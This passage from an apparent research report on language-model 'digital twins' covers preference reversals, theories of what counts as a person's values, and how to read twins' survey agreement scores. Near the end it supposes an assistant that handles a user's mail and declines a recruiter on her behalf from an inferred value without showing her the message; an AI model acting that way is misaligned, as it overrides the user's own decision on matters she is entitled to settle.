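Tversky and his co-authors explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, which means that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. The selling price and the prize are both in dollars, but the odds are not. People who price the long shot seem to start from $40 and adjust downwards for the poor odds, usually not far enough. With the safe bet, they start from $4 and hardly need to adjust. Choosing between the bets doesn't require a number, so the prize doesn't get this extra weight.

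If this is right, reversals should become rarer when the prize is not money. Slovic and two colleagues tested this by replacing the cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, and the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility therefore seems to explain much of the effect, but not all. In another experiment, researchers used a computer display to record what people looked at. People whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them.

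The unit in which people state values can also reverse their preferences outside gambling. Chapman and Johnson (1995), in *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*, asked people to value health items, such as a treatment that would give them perfect eyesight, and commodities, such as a day's holiday in Bermuda. The health items ranked higher when people stated values in life expectancy, and the commodities ranked higher when they used money. A pharmacy that asks patients what its services are worth in dollars may get a different ranking from one that asks what they are worth in health.

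Even two questions about price can give different results. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the predicted reversal in 42.5% of answers when they asked students for the least they would sell a bet for, and in 27% when they asked for the most they would pay for one, although the bets also differed. Owning something tends to raise the value people put on it, which the economist Richard Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017).

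Slovic also compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. Some of his participants, for example, matched typists who differed in speed and accuracy. When participants later chose between two options they had made equal, they tended to take the one that was better on the feature they considered more important. Dana might tell an interviewer that an extra $30,000 a year would exactly make up for the travel. If family matters more to her than money, she may then turn down the job at that salary. A twin that learned her trade-off from the $30,000 answer would give family too little weight to predict her choice.

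### One option at a time

People may also rank options differently when they see them together than when they see each alone. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay $27 on average for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one were willing to pay $24 on average for the smaller and $20 for the larger.

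Hsee attributes the reversal to the difficulty of judging some features alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anybody can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people compare the dictionaries side by side, the number of entries becomes easy to judge and outweighs the cover. Different people gave the separate and joint valuations, so the experiment shows that the average ranking reverses but doesn't identify any individual whose ranking reversed.

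Many real decisions involve only one option. Dana gets one offer, and she can easily picture three nights a week in a hotel but may have little idea whether the salary is good for the work. If her firm let her choose between two new posts, she might give the salaries much more weight. The same problem arises when a company shows simulated customers two versions of a product together but the shop will stock only one.

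### Reversals with delay

Compatibility also predicts reversals between payments at different dates. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment. But when people named the smallest immediate sum they would accept for each, they asked more for the later payment 75% of the time. More than half of the answers reversed between the two tasks.

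A different kind of reversal comes from the passing of time, even if the question stays the same. Economists often describe it with a formula that David Laibson popularised in the 1990s:

value now = β × δᵗ × payment, for a payment t weeks away

An immediate payment counts in full. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces a payment's value a little more with each week of delay. The factor β represents present bias and reduces the value of every delayed payment by the same proportion, whether the delay is a week or a year.

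Someone with a β of 0.8 is offered $100 now or $110 in a week. If δ is set to 1, because ordinary discounting over a week is tiny, they compare 100 with 0.8 × 110 = 88 and take the $100. If both payments are delayed by a year, they compare 0.8 × 100 = 80 with 0.8 × 110 = 88 and prefer to wait for the $110. When the year is up and they can choose again, the $100 is immediate, so they take it.

For these sums, anyone with a β below about 0.91 will reverse, so the pair can't distinguish mild present bias from severe. To estimate β, a researcher has to vary the later payment. With a β of 0.8, for example, a person should wait a week only for more than $125. The reversal can also have other causes. Someone may take the $100 because the rent is due tomorrow, or because they doubt that the experimenter will deliver the later payment. Neither reason favors the smaller payment when both are a year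 away.

Interviews tend to record what people prefer when a choice is still far off. Dana may say in January that from March she will keep Friday evenings free. One Friday in March a client calls, and she deals with the matter because the relief of settling it at once outweighs the benefits of a free evening, which mostly come later. By Monday she again intends to keep Fridays free. Her ranking flips back each time the moment has passed, so her values have not changed in a lasting way. A twin built from the January interview may describe her plans perfectly but wrongly predict what she does on most Fridays.

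### Constructed or discovered

These results have led to a dispute about whether people have settled preferences before someone asks. Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while they answer, using whatever the procedure makes prominent. He quotes Amos Tversky and Thaler's comparison with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches.

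Taken literally, the idea that people construct their preferences goes too far. Nobody has to construct a preference for $10 over $5, and the students in the experiments were quite consistent within each task. The idea is more convincing for unfamiliar options that differ in several ways at once, where people have to make trade-offs they have never made before.

Plott defends a different view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people do have consistent preferences but may not know them when they first meet a task. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they find out what they want, and their choices become stable. Plott had already conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he kept the theory because no alternative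 explained as much.

Repeated markets are the natural test, but the evidence from them is mixed. Slovic reports that reversals survived when participants could trade bets with each other, and also in an experiment that repeatedly took money from participants by exploiting their inconsistent choices. Two later teams eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team was James Cox and Grether; Grether had failed to remove the effect by other means in 1979. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) compared people's decisions in paired market and non-market settings to find out why those decisions differ.

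This shows that people can learn to be consistent. It is weaker evidence that they discover a preference they had all along, because someone who loses money with every reversal has a reason to make their prices consistent regardless of what they prefer. Traders may also copy the prices they have just seen. An experiment that supported discovery would have to show that people who learn in different markets end up with rankings that match their own tastes, and keep those rankings when the penalties stop.

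The two views have similar implications for most of the decisions a twin has to predict. Even if Plott is right, people should have stable preferences mainly where they have had practice, such as buying coffee or choosing a route to work. Dana has been offered a job like this only once, so she can't settle on an answer by taking it 20 times and losing money on her mistakes, as she might in a market.

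### Testing a simulation with two formats

A simulation of Dana can therefore only aim to predict her response to a particular procedure, which includes the question, the units, the alternatives shown and how far off the outcomes are. Its builder should use the procedure she will meet in life. An employer who wants to know which of two jobs she will take should have the simulation choose between them, while one who wants to know what salary she will ask for should have it name a figure. Doing well on one of these tests does not show that the simulation would do well on the other.

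A builder can also test whether the simulation responds to the procedure as its person does, by asking both for the same preference in two formats. Half of the people first choose between two options and later, after other tasks, price each one separately. The other half do this in the opposite order. The twin goes through the same steps as its person, and neither of the person's answers may appear in its prompt. It is best to run the test both with and without the twin's own first answer in the prompt when it gives the second. People remember some of their first answers, but a model with the whole conversation in its prompt can use its first answer to make the second agree. The options should be new, since the classic bets are probably in the model's training data.

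Suppose 200 people take the test with one pair of bets. Half choose the safe bet, and 60 of those 100 then price the long shot higher. Nobody makes the opposite reversal. Twins that predicted every choice correctly, but always priced the chosen bet higher, would match all 200 choices and 140 of the 200 price rankings. Their overall agreement would be 85%, even though they reproduced none of the 60 reversals.

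Now suppose that 60 of the twins do reverse. That matches the rate among the people, but these twins may not belong to the people who reversed. If the twins' reversals fell at random across all 200 people, about 18 would match a person who also reversed. But only someone who picks the safe bet can make this reversal, so if the twins got every choice right and then reversed at random among the 100 people who picked it, about 36 would match. The builder therefore needs an overlap well above 36, say 50, before concluding that the twins can identify who reverses. Testing the people again a few weeks later would show how stable their reversals are, and so how high the overlap could reasonably go.

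### How twins and language models compare with people

So far, digital twins have reproduced only some human biases. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used six language models to build twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of detailed survey answers from about 2,000 Americans. They then tested the twins for 16 effects that the real participants had shown in classic experiments on judgement and choice. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of these effects.

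When the twins failed to reproduce human choices, they mostly erred towards the textbook answer. When people predict a series of random events, many spread their guesses in proportion to the odds, although always guessing the likelier event wins more often. Only 30% of the participants always guessed the likelier event, but the twins did so with every model. In a scenario about a vaccine that carries a risk of its own, about 45% of people typically refuse it, compared with 0.2% to 9.4% of twins in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures. Twins built with the DeepSeek models did not change their attitude to risk when the question described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

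One task mentioned a number before asking how many countries there are in Africa. People's estimates normally shift towards the number mentioned. With three of the models, the twins gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. The models were evidently using knowledge that most of the people they were meant to simulate didn't have.

Average accuracy did not reveal this weakness. It varied little across models, from 67.8% to 72.0%, and the most accurate model reproduced only 7 of the 16 effects. DeepSeek V4-Flash, which ranked fourth in accuracy, reproduced 11, so the weakness is not the same in all models. But 11 of the 16 experiments compared separate groups of people who saw different versions of a question. Reproducing one of those effects shows that the average twin shifted as the average person did, not that the right individuals shifted. The evidence on individuals is discouraging,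 with correlations across people mostly below .30 and no better than a random baseline in about half of the tasks.

Simulations can also go wrong on risky choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same bets to 20 language models and 360 Americans. They varied the order of the bets, whether they were worded as gains or losses, and whether the odds appeared as percentages or as a list of past results. They did not ask the models to imitate anyone, so the results describe the models that developers use to build twins, before any personal data is added.

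The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematics problems, chose almost entirely by expected payoff. Among the leading ones, the correlation between their choices and those based purely on expected payoff ranged from .86 to 1, compared with .14 for people. Conversational models followed expected payoffs less closely, with correlations under .5, but were not much closer to people. No leading model's choices correlated with people's above .42. Ge and colleagues had picked bets on which people are known to depart from expected payoffs, so the gap between models and people would probably be smaller on everyday decisions.

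A conversational model is less rational, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better choice for a twin. The conversational models changed their answers with the order of the bets and with the gain or loss wording much more than people did, and in both respects people were closer to the reasoning models. When the odds appeared as a list of past results, the models' choices became more like the people's original ones, while the people moved in the other direction, towards the expected payoff. A twin built on a conversational model could reverse its preferences about as often as its person, but in response to different changes. A builder who counted reversals without checking who made them and when would miss this.

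## Deciding what counts as a person's values

A twin could reproduce a person's every choice and reversal, and its builder would still not know which choices express the person's values. Someone designing an assistant needs to know this, although someone forecasting sales does not. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of what valuing something means, and these lead to different conclusions about what a person values when their words and actions conflict.

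### Ratings and choices

The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as a lasting belief that one way of behaving, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. In the survey he published in 1973, people ranked 18 goals and then 18 ways of behaving. Dana could not have given both "family security" and "a sense of accomplishment" a five in that survey, because she would have had to rank one above the other. Shalom Schwartz, who drew up the list of ten broad values, likewise treats values as goals that differ in importance and serve as guiding principles across situations. Values appeal to someone building a twin mainly because they apply so broadly. If Dana puts security ahead of excitement, a twin can make a reasonable guess about her mortgage, holidays and pension, even if nobody asked her about them.

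People mean different things by the same word. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe three kinds of honesty. One person qualifies each claim to fit the evidence, another watches for ways the listener might misunderstand, and a third tries to speak in a way that feels true to himself. All three might rate honesty 5 out of 5 but respond quite differently when a friend asks what they think of his bad novel. People may also rate a principle highly because they think they ought to live by it.

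Economists have mostly inferred values from choices instead. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that if someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the first. An economist can then check whether the person's other choices are consistent with that preference. Ian Little, whom Martins quotes, thought this method more scientifically respectable because it explains behaviour without referring to anything else. Choices also show how people trade one thing off against another, which ratings do not show.

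But people can choose something for reasons other than wanting it. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) objected that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and that the chooser's own welfare is only one of them. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you help someone because their suffering upsets you, and you feel better once it stops. You act from commitment if you help because you think the suffering is wrong, even though helping leaves you no better off. Suppose Dana stays late to finish a colleague's report because she promised to. An observer who concludes that she prefers the office to her home will wrongly predict what she does on evenings when she has promised nothing.

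A defender of revealed preference can reply that Dana prefers keeping her promises to going home. That may be true, but the observer can't learn it from this one choice. If the defender can add a new preference after every surprising choice, the account will fit anything Dana does and predict very little.

Choices can also depend heavily on things that have nothing to do with values. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe four American companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. Six months after joining the company, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Employees hired before and after the change are unlikely to have had such different values. In a lecture on similar plans, Laibson (2010) lists participation rates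 of 50%, 70% and 90% under three procedures and asks which is the normative preference, meaning the one that represents the employees' real interests.

### The unwilling addict

Samuelson's approach leaves no room for weakness of will, or akrasia, because if whatever a person does reveals what they prefer, nobody can do something they think is worse. According to the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, people in his field agreed until recently that weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement of what is best, all things considered, though some now dispute this.

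Harry Frankfurt offered an influential account of such cases in 1971. One of his examples is an addict who wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this third want a second-order volition, a want about which of one's desires should lead to action. The addict takes the drug anyway, but he identifies with the desire to refrain. Frankfurt's account explains how someone can act on a desire without accepting it as truly their own.

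In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) replies to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is only one more desire. The addict might not care which of his second-order volitions wins, and the same question would arise about third-order ones. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing themselves decisively to one desire. Watson finds this arbitrary, and thinks that if commitment can end the series, the higher orders are unnecessary. He argues that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing before they ask anything about their own desires.

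Watson therefore distinguishes two systems. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, lead them to judge what is best to do. Their motivational system consists of whatever moves them to act. The two overlap a good deal but can differ. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no merit in doing so, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. Watson identifies people's values with the principles and ends they would describe, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

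On this view the addict's words can be better evidence of his values than his deeds, but they aren't enough on their own. Watson adds that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against their having it. Many smokers do act on their stated wish to quit. Beshears and colleagues cite an American survey in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying. The attempts are better evidence than the statements, because going a day without cigarettes is harder than telling an interviewer that you want to quit.

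David Lewis allows people to be wrong about their values even when they are calm. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) says that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing he means wanting to want something, and his ideal conditions include imagining it as fully as possible. This account fits Dana, who has never lived out of a suitcase and may misjudge how much that life would matter to her. But it is hard to apply, because no one can observe what she would value after imagining that life as fully as possible.

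Accounts based on reflection also have to explain why a considered judgement should have authority. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that unless Watson can give reasons for ranking a person's rational values above their desires, he has only moved Frankfurt's regress from desires to values. The objection matters most when someone has reflected sincerely but used principles absorbed from a bad society.

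### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim to escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he has grown up believing that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him is theft. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't, and says that the man is white. He concludes that he was too weak to do right.

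Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads Huck's lie to the slave hunters as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy. He points out that Huck has several arguments for giving Jim up but none for protecting him. When Jim praises him for keeping his promise, Huck just feels sick. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later used the term inverse akrasia for such cases, in which a person does the right thing against their own judgement. They think readers rightly see the lie as evidence of what kind of boy Huck is. In her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly goes further and argues that people can sometimes be more rational when they act against their best judgement than when they follow it.

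Not everybody accepts this reading. James Montmarquet argues that Huck deserves no praise because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this claim. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is so blind to his own motives. About ten years after writing the novel, Twain introduced the scene as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton takes this to mean that Huck can recognise the pull towards Jim as a moral one. If so, Huck is torn between two moral demands but can put only one into words.

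The builder has much the same problem on either reading, because a twin trained on an interview with Huck would hand Jim over, which Huck himself did not do.

One way to make sense of Huck is to identify values with what a person cares about, whether or not they endorse it. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes the most detailed account of this kind, by Chandra Sripada. For Sripada, caring about something means having a set of dispositions: wanting things for its sake, trying to keep that motivation alive if it fades, tending to judge the thing favourably, and feeling joy, fear or grief as it fares well or badly. A person cares about the thing if and only if they have this set of dispositions, whatever they say about it.

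Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is to believe it is good, to be open to emotions about it, to regard those emotions as deserved, and to treat it as a source of reasons for acting. His account distinguishes valuing something from merely believing it has value, since most people believe that many things that play no part in their lives are good. It also explains how Huck can value his friendship with Jim while believing he should betray him. But Dana could meet all four conditions for both her family and her work, so the account doesn't settle which she would put first.

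Rudy-Hiller points out that it is hard to infer what people care about from their acts, because an observer can redescribe almost any act so that it expresses some care. An observer might say, for instance, that the unwilling addict cares about pleasure. Even a long record of similar acts can mislead, because a norm can guide what people do without connecting to anything they care about. Rudy-Hiller's example is someone who has kept a strict kosher diet since childhood and realises one day that the rules mean nothing to them. An interpretation of an act therefore needs support from the person's wider pattern of feeling and effort.

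Builders may also credit people with whichever of their values the builders happen to like. Readers approve of Huck's lie, so it is easy to treat the lie as expressing the real Huck. But if a manager sincerely says that he hires on merit and keeps choosing people from his own university, the same reasoning suggests that his choices may express his values better than his principles do. A builder who trusted deeds over words only when the deeds were kinder would produce a population of twins nicer than the people they simulate.

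### Policies and attention

Michael Bratman's account applies best when a person's judgement doesn't favour either option and their feelings pull both ways. On his account, valuing is having a standing policy about how much weight to give a consideration when deliberating. Dana may think that a life centred on work and a life centred on home are both good, and that no fact makes one better. She can still decide that from now on a client's convenience will not count as a reason to leave the dinner table. Her colleague may share all her opinions about the good life and adopt the opposite policy. Bratman's account also explains how values make a life coherent over time, because a policy adopted in January is supposed to guide decisions in March.

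Dana's plan to keep her Friday evenings free shows the weakness of this approach. If she drops the plan whenever a client calls, it is doubtful that she has a policy rather than a wish to have one. The approach has the opposite problem with Huck, who has no policy of giving weight to Jim's freedom. If he has any policy, it is to respect property.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of criteria that a person often uses together in a particular kind of choice and regards as part of living well. Criteria are what people pay attention to when they choose. If you are picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and look for somewhere quiet enough to talk intimately. Both are criteria, but only the second could be part of a value, because it connects with something you want to honour or cherish.

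To find these criteria, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. When a participant offered a political slogan, the interviewer asked about a meaningful choice they had made themselves and what they had attended to when making it. It then wrote the criteria on a "values card" for the participant to check. A slogan about authority might become a wish to help the girl find people in her life with more experience. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adopts the same account, partly because the questions filter out slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that these values are harder to fake, because people know what to look for in a kind of choice only if they have made such choices.

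This is much more useful to a twin than the word "family". If Dana looks for moments when her children are likely to talk without being asked, the twin can apply that to a holiday or a new car as well as a job. Still, a values card records what people say they attend to, and they may report the criteria that best justify a choice they made for other reasons. A fluent interviewer may even suggest a better reason than the one they had. In the study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, which is good evidence that they recognised themselves in the result but much weaker evidence that the criteria had governed their choices. A builder could test this by changing one criterion at a time. If unprompted talk with her children does guide Dana's choices, she should be more reluctant to give up the school run than an evening when they are at football.

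Cards don't provide weights either. Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which of two values is wiser in a given context. That may be the right question for their purpose, training a chatbot to serve many people, but the answer doesn't show which value a particular person will follow.

### Settling a conflict between word and deed

The addict's words seem to express his values better than his act does, and the reverse seems true of Huck, so a builder can't always favor one kind of evidence. The builder has to judge from the surrounding evidence, but should first check that the person's words and actions conflict at all. Under the Campbell paradigm, someone who praises family life but accepts a job with travel may be attached to family life, but too weakly to turn down the job. If a conflict remains, the following checks can help show whether the words or the actions are less reliable.

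1. **Constraint.** Find out what else the person could have done. If Dana takes the job to pay the mortgage, the best evidence of her priorities is what she does when the constraint loosens, for instance after an inheritance.

2. **Passive choice.** Check whether the person decided or just left things as they were. At one company in the research by Beshears and colleagues, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. Another firm required new employees to state a decision within 30 days. About 95% did so, and enrolment fell between the rates for signing up and opting out, somewhat closer to the latter. An explicit decision of this kind is better evidence than a default that someone never got round to changing.

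3. **Mistake.** Ask whether the person understood the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call a choice suspect when the chooser misperceived what was available, and a mistake when choices that are not suspect contradict it. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be run over. Beshears and colleagues add warning signs: the decision is complicated, the person has little experience of it, somebody has been marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits come at different times. New credit card holders, for example, pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and most of them are not showing a taste for paying late. The builder needs separate evidence of misunderstanding, such as a short test of what the person knew. Otherwise any inconvenient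 choice can become a "mistake".

4. **Habit and craving.** See whether the act depends on a cue. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts the brain system that forecasts rewards, but only in the presence of cues linked to the drug. They would therefore give more weight to what the addict chooses away from those cues, including commitments made in advance. For an ordinary habit, a change of routine can serve as a test. If Dana stops checking her mail at dinner as soon as her phone charger moves to another room, the checking probably didn't express much devotion to her clients.

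5. **Social pressure on the answer.** Consider who was asking, and what it would have cost to answer differently. A parent may find it almost impossible to tell an interviewer that work comes first. Asking again in private, or asking which of two respectable things the person would give up, makes the awkward answer easier. Pressure can also work from the inside. Watson notes that people often express attitudes from their upbringing in the language of values, and feel guilty when they act against them, without believing on reflection that the attitudes are justified.

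6. **Later regret.** Ask how the person feels afterwards, and compare this with how they would have felt about the alternative. Huck feels miserable after lying to the slave hunters, which by itself would suggest that he had betrayed his values. But he also works out that he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up. Regret is more informative when it leads to some effort to undo the choice or avoid repeating it.

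7. **The person's own verdict.** Describe the statement and the act to the person and ask what they make of them. Dana may withdraw the statement, disown the act, or explain a circumstance that removes the conflict. Beshears and colleagues rightly think it would be strange to infer what someone really prefers without considering their own view. But the verdict is another statement and can be subject to the same pressure as the first, so it shouldn't automatically override the rest.

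If most of the problems affect the action, the builder has reason to trust the words, and vice versa. The addict's craving makes his action weaker evidence of his values, while his attempts to quit support his words. Huck's words repeat what everyone around him taught, but his action fits everything else he has done for Jim on the journey. If the evidence is evenly split, the builder should record both the words and the action and leave the conflict unresolved, because a single answer would hide something true about the person.

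### Where the tests run out

Both economics papers try to judge what makes people better off, and both acknowledge questions their methods can't settle. Beshears and colleagues list six ways to identify a person's real interests, including active decisions, the choices of experienced people and self-reports. They consider none of these ideal and would have a government advise people only where the measures tend to agree. The choices of experienced people don't help with a decision like Dana's, which she may face only once.

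Bernheim and Rangel are stricter about respecting choice. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Dana keeps Friday evenings free when she decides a month ahead but gives them to clients when she decides on the day. If neither choice is suspect, the method leaves the two options unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel show why Dana can't settle this herself by saying which of her choices should count. She would have to say so before the Friday in question, with the same detachment as when she made her original plan, so her answer would naturally favor the plan. It therefore couldn't provide a neutral way to decide between choices made in advance and choices made on the spot. Asking her how much authority that answer should have only adds another choice to weigh. The builder can't settle the matter by counting choices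 either. If Dana plans one free Friday in ten separate conversations and gives it up once, the count favors the plan ten to one, but that ratio depends entirely on how often somebody asked. A rare choice may also be the one she made with the clearest understanding.

The checks are good at exposing pressure and confusion, but they share another limit. Even after pressure and confusion are removed, a person's considered judgement may conflict with what they care about. Which of the two counts as the person's values then depends on the account of values the builder has adopted.

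### Dana turns the job down

Suppose Dana spends a quiet weekend thinking about the promotion. She decides she should take it, because the children are old enough, her partner is willing, and she has wanted to lead a team for years. On Monday she opens the contract, finds she can't sign it, and declines.

The checks reveal little wrong with either her judgement or her refusal. She could afford both options, understood the terms and had to make an active decision. Her partner and manager had both told her either answer was fine. She partly regrets refusing, feeling relieved at the school gate but irritated whenever she meets the colleague who got the job. When a friend points out the conflict, she says she still thinks she should have accepted.

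On Watson's account, taking the job would have expressed Dana's values. He discusses a person who is reluctant to move away from their family purely because of their upbringing, and who doesn't think they ought to stay. If Dana's reluctance is like that, her refusal resembles the addict's relapse, because something she doesn't endorse kept her from doing what she thought best.

An account based on caring can give the opposite answer. Dana rearranges meetings for school plays, worries for days when her son falls out with a friend, and made an effort to be home more after a busy year in which she felt the family drifting apart. This fits Sripada's pattern almost exactly. On this account, her refusal resembles Huck's lie, because she acted on something she cares about deeply but had given too little weight in the arguments she assembled over the weekend.

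More evidence could bring the accounts closer to agreement. If Dana felt only guilt at the thought of leaving, took no pleasure in the evenings at home, and stopped minding once she knew her own mother approved, even a care theorist would suspect that she was in the grip of a norm. If a long talk led her to conclude that the weekend's arguments had left out what she loves about ordinary evenings, Watson too would count the refusal as expressing her values. Without such evidence, the builder has to choose an account or leave the question open.

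An employer who wants to know whether Dana would accept a similar offer next month should expect another refusal on either account. The choice of account matters more if a recruiter writes to her about such a job and an assistant handles her mail. The assistant would keep the conversation going if it followed Watson, and perhaps remind her of what she concluded that weekend, but would politely decline if it followed Sripada. It would be safer to show Dana the message, but a twin that treated her values as settled would give the assistant no reason to do so.

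### Matching the target to the use

A builder should therefore decide what the simulation is for before deciding what counts as an accurate simulation of a person. A model used for forecasting needs to include people's mistakes, habits and defaults, because these will still affect what they choose. If the model is used in an assistant, it needs to identify which of these the user would rather be rid of.

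| Use | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a poll | The answer people would give to the question as worded | Held-out survey answers, including their totals and spread |
| Forecasting purchases or prescription refills | What people will do under the conditions they will actually face, mistakes and habits included | Sales, pharmacy records and other recorded choices under similar conditions |
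| Acting on someone's behalf | What the person endorses and cares about, with unresolved conflicts marked so that the assistant asks first | Active, informed choices; efforts to undo past choices; the person's corrections and their verdicts on conflicts |
| Working out what someone would value after more experience | The judgement they would reach once they knew what the options were like | Their own later choices and verdicts, and those of similar people who took either path |

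## Reading a survey agreement score

The best-known scores for digital twins measure agreement with held-out survey answers, which is mainly what a pollster needs. These scores often look high, at 85% or more, partly because of what researchers divide by and partly because people answer many questions alike. To judge such a score, a reader needs to know how high a predictor could score without knowing anything about the person.

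### From 85% to 92% at Stanford

In the 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues gave the twins only the interviews. The twins picked the same answer as their person on 68.85% of the General Social Survey questions. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalized accuracy:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

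Stanford HAI and Sequoia Capital repeated this 85% figure. The twins matched slightly more than two thirds of the answers, so the figure doesn't mean they got 85% right.

For the November 2026 version, with its 72.8% for the fullest twins and 79.5% for the participants, the same division gives 0.92.

Better simulation does not account for the whole rise. The researchers also switched models, added the survey answers to the prompt, and cut the number of scored questions from 177 to 150. With interviews alone, as in 2024, the new twins matched 69.4% of answers, for a normalized accuracy of 0.87. The participants' own consistency also fell between the versions, even though the researchers reused the same people's answers. The 27 dropped questions included facts such as whether someone had ever been widowed or served in the armed forces, and people rarely change their answers to those within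 two weeks.

Park and colleagues also scored some predictors that were given little or no information about the person. The last two columns of this table show how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the participants' own consistency each predictor closes.

| Predictor | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Distance covered from random guessing | Distance covered from the most common answer |
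|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | 0% | – |
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 55% | 0% |
| Twins with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 57% | 5% |
| Twins with interviews | 69.4% | 87% | 77% | 50% |
| Twins with interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Giving every participant the most common answer would produce a normalized accuracy of 75%, and twins that know a person's age, race and party barely improve on that. Interviews and surveys help a good deal, raising the twins' score to 92%. This is a respectable result but less impressive than it sounds, because it is only about two thirds of the way from 75% to the 100% that represents participants' own consistency.

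Cohen's kappa is another way to discount answers that most people share. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often the twins and the people choose each option:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Twins with only demographics matched 65% of participants' answers about facts and behaviours, but their kappa was 0.08, so they captured almost nothing about how participants differed from one another. Twins with interviews and surveys matched 81% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.63 for the participants themselves.

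### What the second set of answers measures

Dividing by test–retest agreement makes sense because a twin shouldn't be expected to predict answers that the person gives inconsistently. The two-week figure also seems a fair benchmark. Park and colleagues compared it with reliability estimates from people who had answered the General Social Survey three times, two years apart. On 131 shared questions, the two-week correlations averaged 0.81 and the estimated reliabilities averaged 0.73. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would raise the two-week figure and make the benchmark harder to meet.

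Still, a person's consistency with their own answers isn't a true ceiling on a twin's accuracy. Suppose a hesitant person picks "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" 20% of the time. If she answers the same question twice, her answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A twin that always picks "agree" will match 80% of her answers, for a normalized accuracy of 0.80/0.68, or about 118%. The twin scores above 100% because it always gives her more likely answer, while she sometimes gives the other one. The Stanford twins are also much more consistent than people, and gave the same answer about 95% of the time when the researchers ran them twice. So a normalized accuracy of 92% doesn't mean that a twin has captured 92% of what there is to know about someone's opinions.

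### The Columbia mega-study

The Stanford twins had often already seen other questions from the survey they were tested on. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people behind the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing news articles. A total of 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each twin was given its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then answered the same new questions as that person.

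Most of the outcomes were ratings or amounts, so the researchers gave credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

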